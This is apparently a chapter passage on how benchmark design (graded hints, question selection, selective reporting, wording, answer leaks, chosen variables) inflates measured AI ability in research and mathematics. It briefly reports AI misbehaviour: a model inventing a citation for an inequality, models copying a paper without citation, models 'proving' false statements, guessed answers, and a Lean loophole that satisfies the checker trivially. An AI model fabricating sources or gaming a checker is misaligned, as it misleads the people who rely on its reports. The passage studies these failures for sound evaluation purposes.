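A tester can also prepare several levels of help in advance and run the same agent at each level. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (Zhao, Magka and colleagues, 2025) does this with a real research competition, the NanoGPT speedrun. Competitors try to train a small language model, the 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2, to a fixed level of accuracy as fast as possible on one machine with eight H100 processors. Between June 2024 and May 2025, they cut the time from 45 minutes to under 3. The improvements included a new training algorithm, Muon, that other researchers later found useful for much larger models.

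The benchmark turns this history into 19 tasks. In each, the agent has to speed up a training script that once held the record. The agent may also receive a description of what the next record holder changed, in one or more of three forms: pseudocode (an outline of the program in simplified code), a text description, or a short mock research paper. A language model drafted these hints, and the researchers checked and corrected them.

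The score is the fraction of the human speedup that the agent recovers:

FSRᵢ = (tᵢ − t′ᵢ₊₁) / (tᵢ − tᵢ₊₁).

Here tᵢ is the training time of the script the agent starts from, tᵢ₊₁ is the time of the next human record, and t′ᵢ₊₁ is the time of the agent's script. If the record fell from 10 minutes to 8 and the agent reaches 9.5, it has recovered a quarter of the speedup, so it scores 0.25. A score of 1 means the agent matched the next record, and a negative score means it made the script slower.

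Zhao and colleagues tested four models with five ways of organizing the search for a better script, from independent attempts to methods that build on earlier attempts. They ran every combination three times, for a total of 6,840 runs. With no hint, every agent recovered less than 20% of the human speedup on average. The ranges below show how average scores with hints varied across the five search methods.

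| Model | Pseudocode | Text | Mini-paper | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 0.40–0.43 | 0.16–0.26 | 0.12–0.25 | 0.24–0.46 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.07–0.20 | 0.06–0.10 | 0.09–0.20 | 0.24–0.41 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.13–0.23 | 0.09–0.19 | 0.15–0.24 | 0.14–0.26 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.05–0.18 | 0.03–0.14 | 0.06–0.34 | 0.10–0.31 |

These models date from early 2025 and much stronger ones have replaced them. Their scores are now mainly of historical interest, but the effects of the hints are still instructive. Pseudocode at least doubled o3-mini's score but did little for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. DeepSeek-R1 generally did worse with a single hint than with none, and Zhao and colleagues suspect that it tried to make the complicated changes and produced code that did not work. All three hints together helped it considerably. With one search method, it scored 0.40 with all three but no higher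 than 0.09 with any one. When o3-mini made independent attempts, however, adding the text description to the pseudocode lowered its score from 0.40 to 0.27.

More background knowledge did not always help either. One record depended on FlexAttention, a software tool that may have been too new to appear in some of the models' training data. When Zhao and colleagues gave the models an explanation of the tool with examples, scores on that task fell from 0.09 to 0.07 for DeepSeek-R1 and from 0.10 to 0.06 for o3-mini.

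To convert a score of this kind into bits, a tester would first have to turn it into a success rate by choosing a threshold, such as recovering half the speedup, and counting how many runs reach it at each level. The choice of threshold would affect the answer, just as the definition of success does in Duncker's box puzzle. Labeling every item in that puzzle raised the share of people whose first solution used the box from 65% to 95%, which is 0.5 bits, but raised the share who eventually solved it by only 0.2 bits.

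### What graded hints can show

Comparing scores across hint levels can help show where an agent is weak. If an agent does well with pseudocode and badly without it, it can probably implement the idea but not find it. If it does badly even with pseudocode, at least part of its trouble is writing code that works. The 2025 agents fit the second case, since even the best of them recovered less than half of the speedup when given a detailed description of the change. Their low scores without hints are therefore weak evidence about the quality of their ideas, because an agent that thought of the right change would often have failed to implement it.

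The comparison is cleanest when each level adds one piece of information to the level below. The three speedrun hints do not build on each other this way. The mini-paper is longer than the pseudocode but was less useful to o3-mini, and it is unclear from the scores whether the format or the content made the difference. Giving the agent a hint also changes its task from looking for any improvement to reproducing a particular one that someone else found.

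Contamination can also distort the comparison. The record scripts are public, and Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the models may have seen some of them in training. An agent that remembers the next record has in effect already received the hint, so its score without a hint will be too high and the hint will seem less useful than it is. This problem grows as newer models train on more recent text.

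But the most serious limitation of graded hints is that they measure only the difference between levels. They don't measure help that every level includes, and the speedrun level with no hint includes a great deal. The agent receives a goal, a working script that was the best in the world at the time, fixed hardware and an exact measure of success. The tasks also begin only at points where Zhao and colleagues knew that a faster script existed. Human competitors had the same goal and starting script at each point, as Zhao and colleagues note, but they did not know whether another improvement was achievable.

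In one of their experiments, o3-mini did much worse without the human starting code, even though it had all three hints about what to change. It had to build on its own earlier code instead of the human record holder's. It recovered about 60% of the speedup on the first task, where it still started from the original human script. On the second, it recovered only about 20%, compared with about 60% when it started from the human record. By the third, it recovered nothing. The comparison is approximate, because the 60% for the second task seems to come from runs with only the text hint, and the experiment covered a single model and search method.

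A tester could keep removing help this way until the agent had no script. Removing the measure of success is harder, because the score depends on it. An agent told only to improve the training of language models might reduce the memory they need or find better training data. The tester could not use the speedrun clock to judge whether that was worth more or less than the next human record.

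## Choosing the question

In both the NanoGPT speedrun and Bubeck's gradient descent experiment, the people who chose the problem knew that a better answer existed, so their choice helped the model before anyone wrote a prompt.

### What selection discloses

A question that appears in a test has usually been heavily filtered. A solver who knows this can infer that the question can be answered with known methods, because somebody has already done so. The solver can also infer that the person who chose the question thought it mattered, and that its answer is short enough to fit the test. Similarly, a student who finds a problem at the end of a textbook chapter on induction knows that induction will probably work, and that an approach needing ten pages of algebra is probably wrong.

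Choosing the question for a solver raises its score even if the solver infers nothing from the choice. Suppose a researcher has 64 ideas for a lemma, and only one has a short proof. The solver can always prove that one and can never prove the others. If it picks an idea at random, it succeeds once in 64 attempts on average. If the researcher gives it the right idea, it succeeds every time, because the researcher has supplied the 6 bits of information needed to pick one idea out of 64.

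Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about rationality and AI risk, made a related point in his 2009 essay *Privileging the Hypothesis*. He imagined a murder in a city of a million people, with no fingerprints or witnesses, where a detective suggests considering whether one resident, Mortimer Q. Snodgrass, did it. The detective's mistake, which Yudkowsky called privileging the hypothesis, is to single out Snodgrass without a reason. Most of the evidence needed to identify the murderer goes into finding a suspect worth considering. It takes about 20 bits of evidence to bring one person in a million up to even odds, and fewer than 7 more to reach 99%.

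Someone who sets a research question usually has evidence for their choice. They may have already solved the problem, or seen attempts at several similar problems fail. The solver benefits from that evidence without collecting it, while a researcher working alone often gets it by spending weeks on questions that lead nowhere.

### First Proof

First Proof gives an unusually open account of how its questions were chosen. In February 2026, eleven researchers published ten questions that had come up in their own work, in fields from symplectic geometry to numerical linear algebra. They had solved all ten but kept the answers offline until about a week later, so the risk of contamination was low even though the models could search the web.

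A solver could still learn a good deal from the choice of questions. Abouzaid and colleagues announced that each one had a proof of roughly five pages or less, a cap they set because of the technical limitations of AI systems at the time. Many of the questions were therefore too minor to publish on their own. Most were lemmas, intermediate steps in larger works whose main results the organizers thought were beyond those systems.

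Abouzaid and colleagues wrote that identifying lemmas like those in First Proof as crucial steps takes significant effort, and that a typical mathematician might create and answer only a few questions of this kind in a year. Someone had to find the smaller statement that the larger argument depended on, and the model started from that statement. They give the example of Perelman's proof of the Poincaré conjecture, which depended on Thurston's new way of thinking about geometric objects and on Hamilton's equations for how such objects change. They say that First Proof does not test the choice of questions or the development of new definitions and theories.

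They tried roughly 20 questions on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.1 Pro and later GPT-5.2 Pro before choosing the ten. They kept a question only if the models found no earlier answer to it, if a model could restate it in its own words from a one-page statement, and if its author agreed to release a suitable proof in time. This excludes every question that its author could not answer, that needs a long proof or that takes more than a page to explain, so they are too generous in describing the result as a sample from the "true distribution" of questions that mathematicians are working on.

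The first round produced no official score. In the organizers' preliminary tests, the best public models struggled with many of the questions with one attempt at each. Many other groups then tried the problems, but Castelvecchi (2026), in *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test*, reported that the organizers did not officially verify those results and that nobody could independently check whether people had helped the models.

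For the second round, in June, the organizers ran the AI systems themselves on ten new problems, with no human help, and 30 mathematicians checked the answers. All four systems were built on publicly available models. The best, from the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Zurich, used several chatbots to check and improve ChatGPT's answers, and it solved six problems. A system from UCLA came second, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro on its own came third, and a system from Princeton came fourth. Three of the problems went unsolved. Much stronger models have appeared since, and the rules excluded some of the best models that were unreleased in June.

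Lauren Williams, one of the organizers, told Castelvecchi that the unsolved problems tended to be further from the published literature in subject or proof ideas. The second problem was new, but several models solved it by adapting a published human solution to a similar problem, which contained most of the method they needed. They copied some phrases line by line without citing the paper.

The mathematician Anna Gilbert, who contributed a problem to this round, described the selection in *First Proof, Second Proof*. The contributors prepared about 20 questions, with solutions of at most eight pages, and the organizers checked whether a model could already solve each one or come close. If they dropped the questions a model could solve, the remaining set would be harder than the original 20, but the page limit makes it easier than research in general. A score of six out of ten is therefore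 a poor estimate of the share of mathematicians' questions that AI could answer in June.

The human score in Castelvecchi's headline needs just as much caution. A mathematician had already solved each problem, so the human score was bound to be ten out of ten. The mathematicians also had as long as they liked, while Gilbert says the plan was to give the AI systems 24 hours. But the mathematicians had to come up with the questions, which the AI systems received in finished form.

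Gilbert also describes an informal test of problem finding from the same workshop. A junior professor uploaded several recent papers from his field and asked the models for follow-on questions. One of their questions was at research level, and answering it would have made a paper. This is promising, although the professor himself chose the papers and recognized that the question was good.

### Famous open problems

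First Proof gives models a finished question that its author had to discover. It is harder to attribute much of AI's success on famous open problems to framing, because everyone has worked from the same public statements for decades.

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 papers by an internal model on 372 open problems. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson described the release in *The Mathocalypse* (2026). It included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot had proposed in 2002. The conjecture is that, for a large enough p, it is NP-hard to find values that satisfy just 1% of a system of equations of the form xᵢ − xⱼ = bᵢⱼ (mod p), even if some choice of values satisfies 99% of them. NP-hard means at least as hard as every problem whose solutions are quick to check. It follows from the conjecture that many optimization problems are hard to solve even approximately.

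Human experts had access to the same statement, literature and record of failed attempts. People could also infer less from the problem's fame than from a problem's selection for First Proof. They knew that the problem mattered, but not whether the conjecture was true, and Aaronson says many of his colleagues doubted it. Nobody knew how long a proof would be, and years of failure suggested that the known methods were not enough.

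Expert opinion could even be misleading. In 2007, Aaronson and Greg Kuperberg asked whether a quantum computer can efficiently carry out any operation on its qubits if it can consult the right classical source of answers. Another result in the release showed that it can, though most experts had expected the opposite.

The Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) is a similar case. It concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether n true-or-false variables can satisfy a list of conditions, each involving three of them. Trying every combination takes about 2ⁿ steps. Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed in 1999 that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps for some fixed c > 0, and other researchers then derived many hardness results from this assumption.

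In late October, OpenAI published an algorithm that refutes it. Lance Fortnow explained the result on the blog Computational Complexity, in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Apart from a smaller factor, the running time is

2^(O(n log log n / √(log n))).

The exponent grows more slowly than any fixed multiple of n, so no positive c can work. A solver who trusted the hypothesis would have had no reason to look for such an algorithm.

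The AI may still have received extra help in its prompts. *Mathematics and AI* (Goldberg, 2026) gives the typical form of a successful request as "Solve problem X, perhaps building on Y and Z", followed by instructions to keep trying and check the results. Naming two earlier works among thousands is a hint, and OpenAI published its prompts for only ten of the 372 results. But such a hint would probably have contributed little to the Unique Games proof, because the leading experts already knew the earlier work well and had not found a proof. According to *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026), OpenAI also said that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent, so a person had little opportunity to steer the work after it began.

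### Why simpler proofs came so quickly

The ETH had stood for 27 years, but within days of OpenAI's announcement, Fortnow could link to two simpler refutations, by Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali. Learning that the hypothesis was false must have helped, though ignorance of the answer may not have been most of the difficulty. A person who knows the hypothesis is false can stop trying to prove it and look for a fast algorithm.

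But O'Donnell and Kintali had more than the answer, because OpenAI had published the whole proof. They also had an easier target. Fortnow notes that they aimed for simplicity rather than the best bounds, and any running time of 2^(o(n)), where the exponent becomes negligible compared with n, is enough to refute the hypothesis.

People simplify human proofs too. In *Reading Messy Proofs* (Computational Complexity, 2026), Fortnow recalls giving up on fully understanding the original proof of the PCP theorem, a central result in complexity theory. Irit Dinur later found a much better proof. Fortnow adds that readers can now ask an AI for help with a difficult step. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the Unique Games Conjecture since about 2009, did this when she asked GPT-6 Astra for key claims scattered across OpenAI's paper.

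Anthropic's refutation of the ETH, by contrast, does not seem to have depended on a leaked answer. Its paper, *A 2^(o(n)) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), was posted soon after OpenAI's and credits an internal Claude model with the discovery. Самойлова (2026), in *Модели OpenAI и Anthropic одновременно опровергли гипотезу экспоненциального времени* for the Russian science outlet N+1, reported that the two companies had reached the result independently. They also released proofs of another conjecture, VP ≠ VNP, on the same day in November. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, reports that these proofs reach different bounds, so neither is likely to be merely a copy of the other. The simplest explanation for both coincidences is that the two companies' models became good enough at about the same time.

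Measuring how much knowing the answer alone helps would require an experiment with graded hints. One group of solvers would receive only the statement of the hypothesis, a second would also learn that it is false, and a third would receive the full proof. O'Donnell and Kintali, like the third group, had the full proof.

The rumors about the Unique Games Conjecture came closer to the middle condition. On September 11, Dor Minzer, an expert on the conjecture at MIT, began receiving messages that OpenAI had a proof. According to Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on 'Unique Games' Proof* (2026), three computer scientists then rushed to publish a milestone result of their own. People who heard the rumor learned that the conjecture was true and that a proof was within reach, but not how to prove it. But the rumor may only have hurried people into publishing what they already had, so it is weak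 evidence that such a disclosure helps anyone find a proof. Some simplifications also take longer. *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026) describes a simpler refutation that appeared about a month after the first ones.

### Fair comparisons and their limits

Framing makes a comparison between AI and people unfair only if it helped one side more than the other. As far as anyone can tell, the AI that produced the Unique Games proof did not have a better statement of the problem than the human experts had, so the proof is good evidence that the AI was better than they were at solving that problem. It did use different resources from theirs, including a great deal of computation and a training set that covers most of published mathematics. Bubeck's experiment was not a fair comparison, because he already knew that the bound could be improved when he chose the problem.

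Even a fair comparison is weak evidence about problem finding if both sides were given the problem. Impagliazzo and Paturi had to notice that one assumption about 3-SAT, the ETH, could help explain why many other problems are hard. For example, if the ETH is true, the obvious way to look for a group of k mutually connected points in a network is close to the best possible. The refutation was important because researchers had spent more than two decades working out consequences like this, and the model was given a question that their work had already made important.

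A fixed question can still leave room for invention. In a talk abstract reproduced in *More podcasts, conversations, talks* (Aaronson, 2026), Moshkovitz says the main innovation in the Unique Games proof is a new code, a way of representing information with redundancy so that errors can be detected. Earlier attempts had got stuck with two well-known codes. Khot had set the goal, but the model had to construct a new code to reach it, so it did part of the work of finding a framework, which Abouzaid and colleagues treat as separate from proving a well-specified statement. Success on a famous problem can therefore show more than an ability to search within a structure that people have supplied.

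Moshkovitz's first reaction to the release was that mathematics might become heavenly for people with vision and creative ideas, because AI could help them check and carry out those ideas. People would then still choose the questions, but the Unique Games result does not show that AI couldn't choose them too.

### Reporting only the successes

Choosing which results to publish is a second form of selection, and it happens after the solver has finished. OpenAI's 372 problems came from about 4,000 that it had given to the model. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, examined the release a few days later and set out what OpenAI claimed:

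| | Number | Share of problems attempted |
|---|---|---|
| Problems attempted | about 4,000 | 100% |
| Problems with published results | 372 | 9% |
| Problems reported as fully solved | about 234 | 6% |

Another 27% of the 372 were solutions of special cases. Leech and colleagues rightly call the overall record insanely impressive, because these were serious open problems and the average result took the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro. They also point out that OpenAI had earlier announced a 45% success rate. The two rates may come from problems of quite different difficulty, which is a good reason to ask how a company chose its problems before drawing strong conclusions from its success rate.

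Selective reporting distorts estimates of how the model would do on the next problem, although a failure on one problem does not make a proof of another any less valid. Someone who saw only the 372 published results might expect the model to make progress on almost any open question, when the published results showed progress on about one in eleven.

The published list can also distort later tests. Suppose another company's model can make progress on the same 372 problems and no others. It would succeed on about 9% of problems drawn at random from the original 4,000, but on every problem drawn from the published list. The difference is about 3.4 bits, and it comes entirely from OpenAI's decision about what to publish.

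OpenAI deserves some credit for disclosing the number of attempts. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says the company released these statistics, along with ten summaries of the model's reasoning, to promote transparency. When a company does not disclose the number, people have to rely on rumors. In September, a mathematician posting as theHigherGeometer (2026) passed on one that OpenAI had tried about 500 problems to get ten solutions it had published earlier, a rate of 2%. Outsiders also cannot run the October model, because OpenAI did not give researchers access to it, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026).

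Knowing which problems the model failed on is more useful than knowing how many. Aaronson was surprised that the release did not include a conjecture about quantum computing that he and Andris Ambainis posed in 2009. "Surely they tried it", he wrote, but he could only guess. By then the startup Physical Superintelligence had proved the conjecture with an internal Claude model, so even if OpenAI's model did fail on it in October, AI could solve it soon afterward. A full list of failures would show the model's limits at the time and give researchers problems for testing later models. It would also help future solvers decide what to work on by showing which problems had resisted a serious attempt.

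## Wording and representation

Two wordings of the same problem can give away very different amounts of the answer. For example, 2ⁿ is larger than n² for n = 1 and for every whole number n from 5 upwards. If a test asks for a proof that 2ⁿ > n² for every n ≥ 5, the solver knows that the claim is true and where the pattern begins, and the 5 suggests a proof by induction that starts there. "Is it true that 2ⁿ > n² for every n ≥ 5?" leaves open whether the claim is true. "Determine all positive integers n for which 2ⁿ > n²" also leaves out the 5, and the solver has to notice the separate case n = 1. "What is the largest n for which 2ⁿ ≤ n²?" has the single answer 4, which a solver can find by trying the first ten values, without proving anything about larger ones.

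### Stating the claim or leaving it open

Researchers often don't know at the start which way the answer will go, and a wrong guess wastes time. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) gave four AI systems a set of problems, one of which was "Is F_w contractible?" F_w is a shape built from cells according to a certain recipe, and a shape is contractible if it can be shrunk continuously to a point. Sucharit Sarkar, who contributed the problem, said that he and his coauthors proved in about an hour that every loop in the shape shrinks to a point. They then spent two or three hours trying to prove the same for every sphere, gave up, looked for a counterexample and found one immediately. The wording "Prove that F_w is not always contractible" would have saved them most of that time. All four AI systems were given the open question and found a counterexample.

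Sam Payne and Jidong Wang contributed a problem about whether a certain symmetry exists, and they listed "understanding that the answer should be affirmative" as the first of three steps in solving it. None of the four systems produced an acceptable solution, and the one from Princeton tried to prove a false statement. It also argued for "no" on a computability theory problem whose answer was "yes". Asking for a proof of the true statement in each problem would have ruled out both mistakes.

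But stating the claim can also tempt a solver to cheat, because a citation is much easier to invent when the solver knows what the theorem should be. Larry Guth asked for a proof of a specific inequality about maps between four-dimensional boxes. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro cited a theorem that matched the inequality almost exactly and deduced the result in a line or two. It attributed the theorem to an earlier paper by Guth, which contains no such theorem.

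The results of this round can't show how much a stated claim helps. Four of the ten problems stated the claim, and 5 of the 15 submissions on them passed, meaning that the referees asked for minor revisions at most. The other six left something open, and 12 of the 24 submissions on them passed. The pass rate was probably lower on the first four because those problems were harder, since no system passed Guth's or the one on von Neumann algebras. Measuring the effect of wording requires testing the same problem with and without the claim stated.

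### Asking for a proof of something false

*BrokenMath* (Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev, 2025) turned problems from 2025 mathematics competitions into requests to prove false statements. For example, a problem about the areas of a hexagon changed from "Find a_max − a_min" to "Show that a_max − a_min = 40". A language model drafted the changes using the official solutions, and a former olympiad medalist discarded any that were too easy to spot, which left 501 problems.

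GPT-5, which did best, offered a proof of the false statement 28.5% of the time, and DeepSeek-V3.1 did so 70.1% of the time. The models relied on the wording most when they could not do the mathematics. On problems that called for a proof, GPT-5 accepted 20.8% of the false claims when it could solve the original problem and 47.2% when it could not. DeepSeek-V3.1's overall rate fell by 34.4 percentage points when it was told to check the statement first.

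Petrov and colleagues also asked a weaker model, Qwen3-4B, to prove the true negation of each false statement. It attempted this in 97.7% of cases. That figure counts attempts rather than correct proofs, but it shows that the model relied almost entirely on the instruction to decide whether to prove or disprove a statement. On a test where every "prove that" is followed by something true, such a model always gets the right direction from the wording. If "yes" and "no" were equally likely, the wording would give up to 1 bit of information to a solver that could prove whichever was true. When the problem would otherwise say "determine all", stating the claim can give away far more, because there are many possible answers.

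Newer models are less likely to accept false claims. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Dekoninck, Jovanović et al., 2026) describes MathArena, a set of regularly updated tests based on recent research papers. In one of them, BrokenArXiv, models must try to prove a claim that a new paper has refuted. GPT-6.1 Sol never claimed to have proved a false statement in the August 2026 set, although the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, sometimes did. This removes much of the danger that a false claim will mislead a model, but true claims can still help even a model that rejects false ones.

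The solver may also react to a problem's reputation. *On Some Problems from the Kourovka Notebook* (2026) presents solutions to eight problems from a well-known collection of open questions in group theory, all found by Aristotle, a formal reasoning agent from the company Harmonic. Aristotle tended to give up on open problems. The mathematicians sometimes got around this by rewording a problem so that Aristotle could not recognize it as open, and it then did better with less information. They also turned difficult steps into intermediate lemmas and gave Aristotle parts of a problem separately. These are ordinary hints, and they make the paper's description of the solutions as autonomous discoveries hard to accept without qualification.

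### Answers that a solver can guess

Many mathematics tests ask for a single number or formula because a computer can grade it easily, but then nobody checks how the solver got there. A random guess at a three-digit number is almost always wrong, but a solver can compute small cases, spot a pattern and extrapolate. Dekoninck and colleagues acknowledge that models can exploit such tests by learning to produce correct answers without solving the problems.

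Their own final-answer test, ArXivMath, includes a check for this kind of leak. A language model extracts a question from a recent paper, and a second pass checks, among other things, whether the question reveals or hints at its answer. A person then reviews it. Some answers can still be guessed. One August question concerns the upper limit of the area that a certain set can cover on a sphere of radius 1. The whole sphere has area 4π, so 0 and 4π are obvious guesses even for someone who cannot prove either.

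GPT-6.1 Sol described all its wrong answers in the August set as guesses. This suggests that some of its correct answers were also guesses, since guesses are sometimes right. A lucky guess scores the same as a full derivation. Counting only the answers that the model describes as derived would be a simple improvement, at least for models that report their guesses this honestly.

Multiple-choice tests give away more because they list the correct answer. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) reports results for a model trained to pick the answer from the options alone, without the question. The model was correct 34% of the time on SuperGPQA, a broad test of graduate-level knowledge, compared with 10% by chance. It reached 51% on MMMU-Pro, where the questions are about images, without seeing the images either. These results are gains of about 1.8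 and 2.4 bits over random guessing among ten options. Neither test is specifically about mathematics, but the weakness comes from the multiple-choice format.

Some of this success takes real knowledge. In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (2025), 12 models answered with and without the question. Extra reasoning time improved accuracy in 27 of 36 model-test combinations when the models had the question, but in only 15 when they had just the options. The models sometimes used crude tricks, such as picking 1.5 because it was a "messy" number. More often they inferred the missing question, which can require the same skills as the test. *BenchMarker* (2026), a toolkit for finding flawed questions, therefore separates true shortcuts from other successes without the question. Models did much better than usual on questions they could answer from the options alone, but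 slightly worse, if anything, on those with true shortcuts.

Test writers can reduce the problem by having the same source write the right and wrong options, as *Which of These Best Describes Multiple Choice Evaluation with LLMs?* (2025) recommends. In HellaSwag, a test of common sense, people wrote the correct answers and a model wrote the wrong ones, so a solver could learn to tell the two styles apart. Fixing a test afterwards is harder. GoldenSwag, a later version, seemed to have less of this problem when researchers prompted models with the options without training them, but a model trained on the options alone scored 93% on it, compared with 87% on the original.

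### Two questions from First Proof

Two questions from First Proof's first round differ sharply in how much they disclose about their solutions. Question 6, by Daniel Spielman, is about ε-light sets of points in a network. A set is ε-light if, whatever numbers are assigned to the network's points, the sum of squared differences across connections inside the set is at most ε times the sum across all connections. Spielman asked whether there is a constant c > 0 such that every network with n points has an ε-light set of at least cεn points for every ε between 0 and 1. His wording does not disclose whether the answer is yes, how large c might be or what method to try.

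In question 10, Tamara Kolda described a large system of equations from data analysis and asked how "an iterative preconditioned conjugate gradient linear solver" could solve it more efficiently. She named the method, listed the parts the explanation should cover and said to avoid any computation as large as the full data table. Anyone answering still had to choose the preconditioner (an approximation that speeds the method up) and find a fast way to do the multiplications.

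Abouzaid and colleagues published the results of their own trials in an appendix. On question 6, Gemini 3 Deep Think produced a purported proof that became very vague towards the end, and Spielman doubted that anyone could complete it. GPT-5.2 Pro reported that it could not answer, though it correctly showed that c could not exceed 1/2. Spielman's proof shows that the answer is yes, with c = 1/42. On question 10, the best AI answer was correct and needed less computation than Kolda's own. It used an idea she had not seen, though she later found the main part of it in an existing paper.

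Two cases are too few to show that wording makes a difference in general. The questions come from different fields and may differ greatly in difficulty, and the literature already contained a useful idea for one of them. Joe Kileel's question 9 also asked whether something exists, and the best answer to it was essentially correct, while some other attempts wrongly concluded that it does not exist. Question 6 was also solved soon afterwards. OpenAI says in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that an internal model solved questions 9 and 10 first and question 6 later in its training, although staff sometimes suggested that it retry promising strategies. A better test would give one model question 6 many times, with half of the attempts reworded as "Prove that c = 1/42 works".

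Researchers who reuse First Proof's problems also need to check the surrounding text for answers. From the second round on, the published reports include the contributors' comments, and the comment on the computability problem gives away the answer: "As it turns out, there is such a structure." *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) describes a later experiment on the third round, in which researchers removed these comments before giving the pages to their system.

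### Answers inside formal statements

Proof checkers avoid the problem of the lucky guess but can introduce a leak of their own. Lean, the most widely used in AI research, is a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. Someone first has to translate the problem into a formal statement. This is straightforward for "prove that", but a theorem has to assert something, and "determine all" asserts nothing. The usual solution is to write the answer into the theorem. The example from the beginning becomes

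{n ≥ 1 : 2ⁿ > n²} = {1} ∪ {n : n ≥ 5},

and the AI only has to prove it. The translation has turned "determine all" into "prove that".

*Formally Solving Answer-Construction Problems in Lean* (2025) notes that most provers face this reduced version, even on tests that allow the harder one. One such test is PutnamBench, a set of problems from the Putnam competition for North American undergraduates. When a problem calls for an answer, PutnamBench stores it separately from the theorem, so a tester can either supply it or leave a blank for the solver to fill. Early results with blanks were poor; FPS, a search-based system introduced in *Beyond Theorem Proving* (2025), solved one PutnamBench problem in that format.

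Scores on PutnamBench have risen greatly since then. *h1* (2026) lists two systems that solved 95.5% of the benchmark's 672 problems, at about $6 per problem. Such a score reflects all the work of solving a competition problem only if the systems had to find the answers themselves. Withholding the answer adds little work for a strong solver when it is a small number that a few calculations would reveal, but when it is an unusual function or an elaborate set, finding it may be most of the work.

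Withholding the answer creates a new loophole. Given a blank on the right-hand side of the equation above, a solver can write

{n ≥ 1 : 2ⁿ > n²} = {n ≥ 1 : 2ⁿ > n²}.

If the solver just repeats the problem's condition as its answer, Lean accepts the proof because the two sides are identical, though the solver has found out nothing. *Efficient Proof Generation for Lean Statements with Multiple Candidate Answers* (2026) explains that Lean checks the proof, not whether the solver derived the answer. A tester can block the trick by comparing the solver's answer with a known one, but an open problem has no known answer. The prover in that paper instead receives several candidate answers at once. It may propose a new one only when the candidates are all whole numbers or all decimals, so it cannot just repeat the condition. It can still guess a number, but it must then prove that the number is right.

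### Kepler's third law in a table

A test writer also chooses the variables, and that choice can matter more than any sentence in the question. The classic example is BACON, which Pat Langley began in the 1970s and developed with Simon and others. It looks for laws in tables of numbers, and three rules are enough to recover Kepler's third law:

- If two columns rise together, calculate their ratio.
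- If one column rises while another falls, calculate their product.
- If a column is nearly constant, report it as a law.

The table below applies the rules to modern values for the six planets Kepler knew. D is a planet's average distance from the Sun relative to the Earth's, and P is the number of years it takes to orbit the Sun.

| Planet | D | P | D/P | D²/P | D³/P² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
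| Mercury | 0.387 | 0.241 | 1.61 | 0.62 | 1.00 |
| Venus | 0.723 | 0.615 | 1.18 | 0.85 | 1.00 |
| Earth | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Mars | 1.524 | 1.881 | 0.81 | 1.23 | 1.00 |
| Jupiter | 5.203 | 11.862 | 0.44 | 2.28 | 1.00 |
| Saturn | 9.537 | 29.457 | 0.32 | 3.09 | 1.00 |

The distance D and the period P rise together, so the program calculates D/P. This ratio falls as D rises, so the program multiplies it by D to get D²/P. D²/P rises as D/P falls, so the program multiplies these two terms and gets D³/P², which is constant. The cube of the distance is therefore proportional to the square of the period, which is Kepler's third law.

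The program needs only three steps because its columns already hold the right variables. An astronomer on Earth does not observe P directly, but sees a planet return to the same position relative to the Sun. This takes 0.32 years for Mercury, 1.60 for Venus, 2.14 for Mars, 1.09 for Jupiter and 1.04 for Saturn. These numbers rise and then fall as the distance grows, so neither the ratio rule nor the product rule applies. Converting them into P requires assuming that the Earth also goes around the Sun, so the choice of these two columns gives the program much of Copernicus's astronomy.

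### How much of the discovery was in the table?

In 1992, David Chalmers, Robert French and Douglas Hofstadter argued in *High-Level Perception, Representation, and Analogy* that BACON succeeded almost entirely because its programmers, with hindsight, had given it data in nearly ideal form. Kepler had a mass of other information, much of it irrelevant or misleading. He had made his name with a theory that the spacing of the planets came from five regular solids nested inside one another. He had to work out which quantities mattered and that an algebraic formula should connect them, whereas BACON's programmers had made both decisions for it. Chalmers and colleagues thought Kepler might have needed only a few hours if he had been given a list of distances and periods and told to find an equation.

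Chalmers and colleagues went further than Csikszentmihalyi, who had complained about preselected data. They argued that forming a representation is a central part of thinking, so a program that relies on people to form its representations omits much of what it was supposed to explain.

BACON's creators had answered part of this in advance. In their 1987 book *Scientific Discovery*, Langley, Simon, Gary Bradshaw and Jan Żytkow presented BACON as a model only of finding laws in data, and treated finding problems and representations as tasks for other programs. That is a reasonable way to divide the research. But Simon also claimed in 1989 that such programs start from essentially the same conditions as the human discoverers, which is very hard to defend for Kepler's law.

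Both sides appealed to the same experiment. In 1990, Yulin Qin and Simon gave 14 university students the distances and periods without saying what the numbers were, and four of them found the law. Simon took this as evidence that discovery needs only ordinary problem solving, since the successful students searched in much the same way as BACON. Chalmers and colleagues took it as evidence that the task had become easy, since students could do in about an hour what had taken Kepler years. The two readings are compatible, but ten of the 14 students failed, so the task still required some discovery even when students were given the right variables.

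Kepler's own history complicates the critics' argument. His first major book, in 1596, already compared the planets' distances and periods and proposed a formula relating them, but it did not fit well. He found the right one in 1618. He had the right two variables for 22 years before he had the law, though he spent much of that time on other work. Copernicus had done much of the work of making those variables available.

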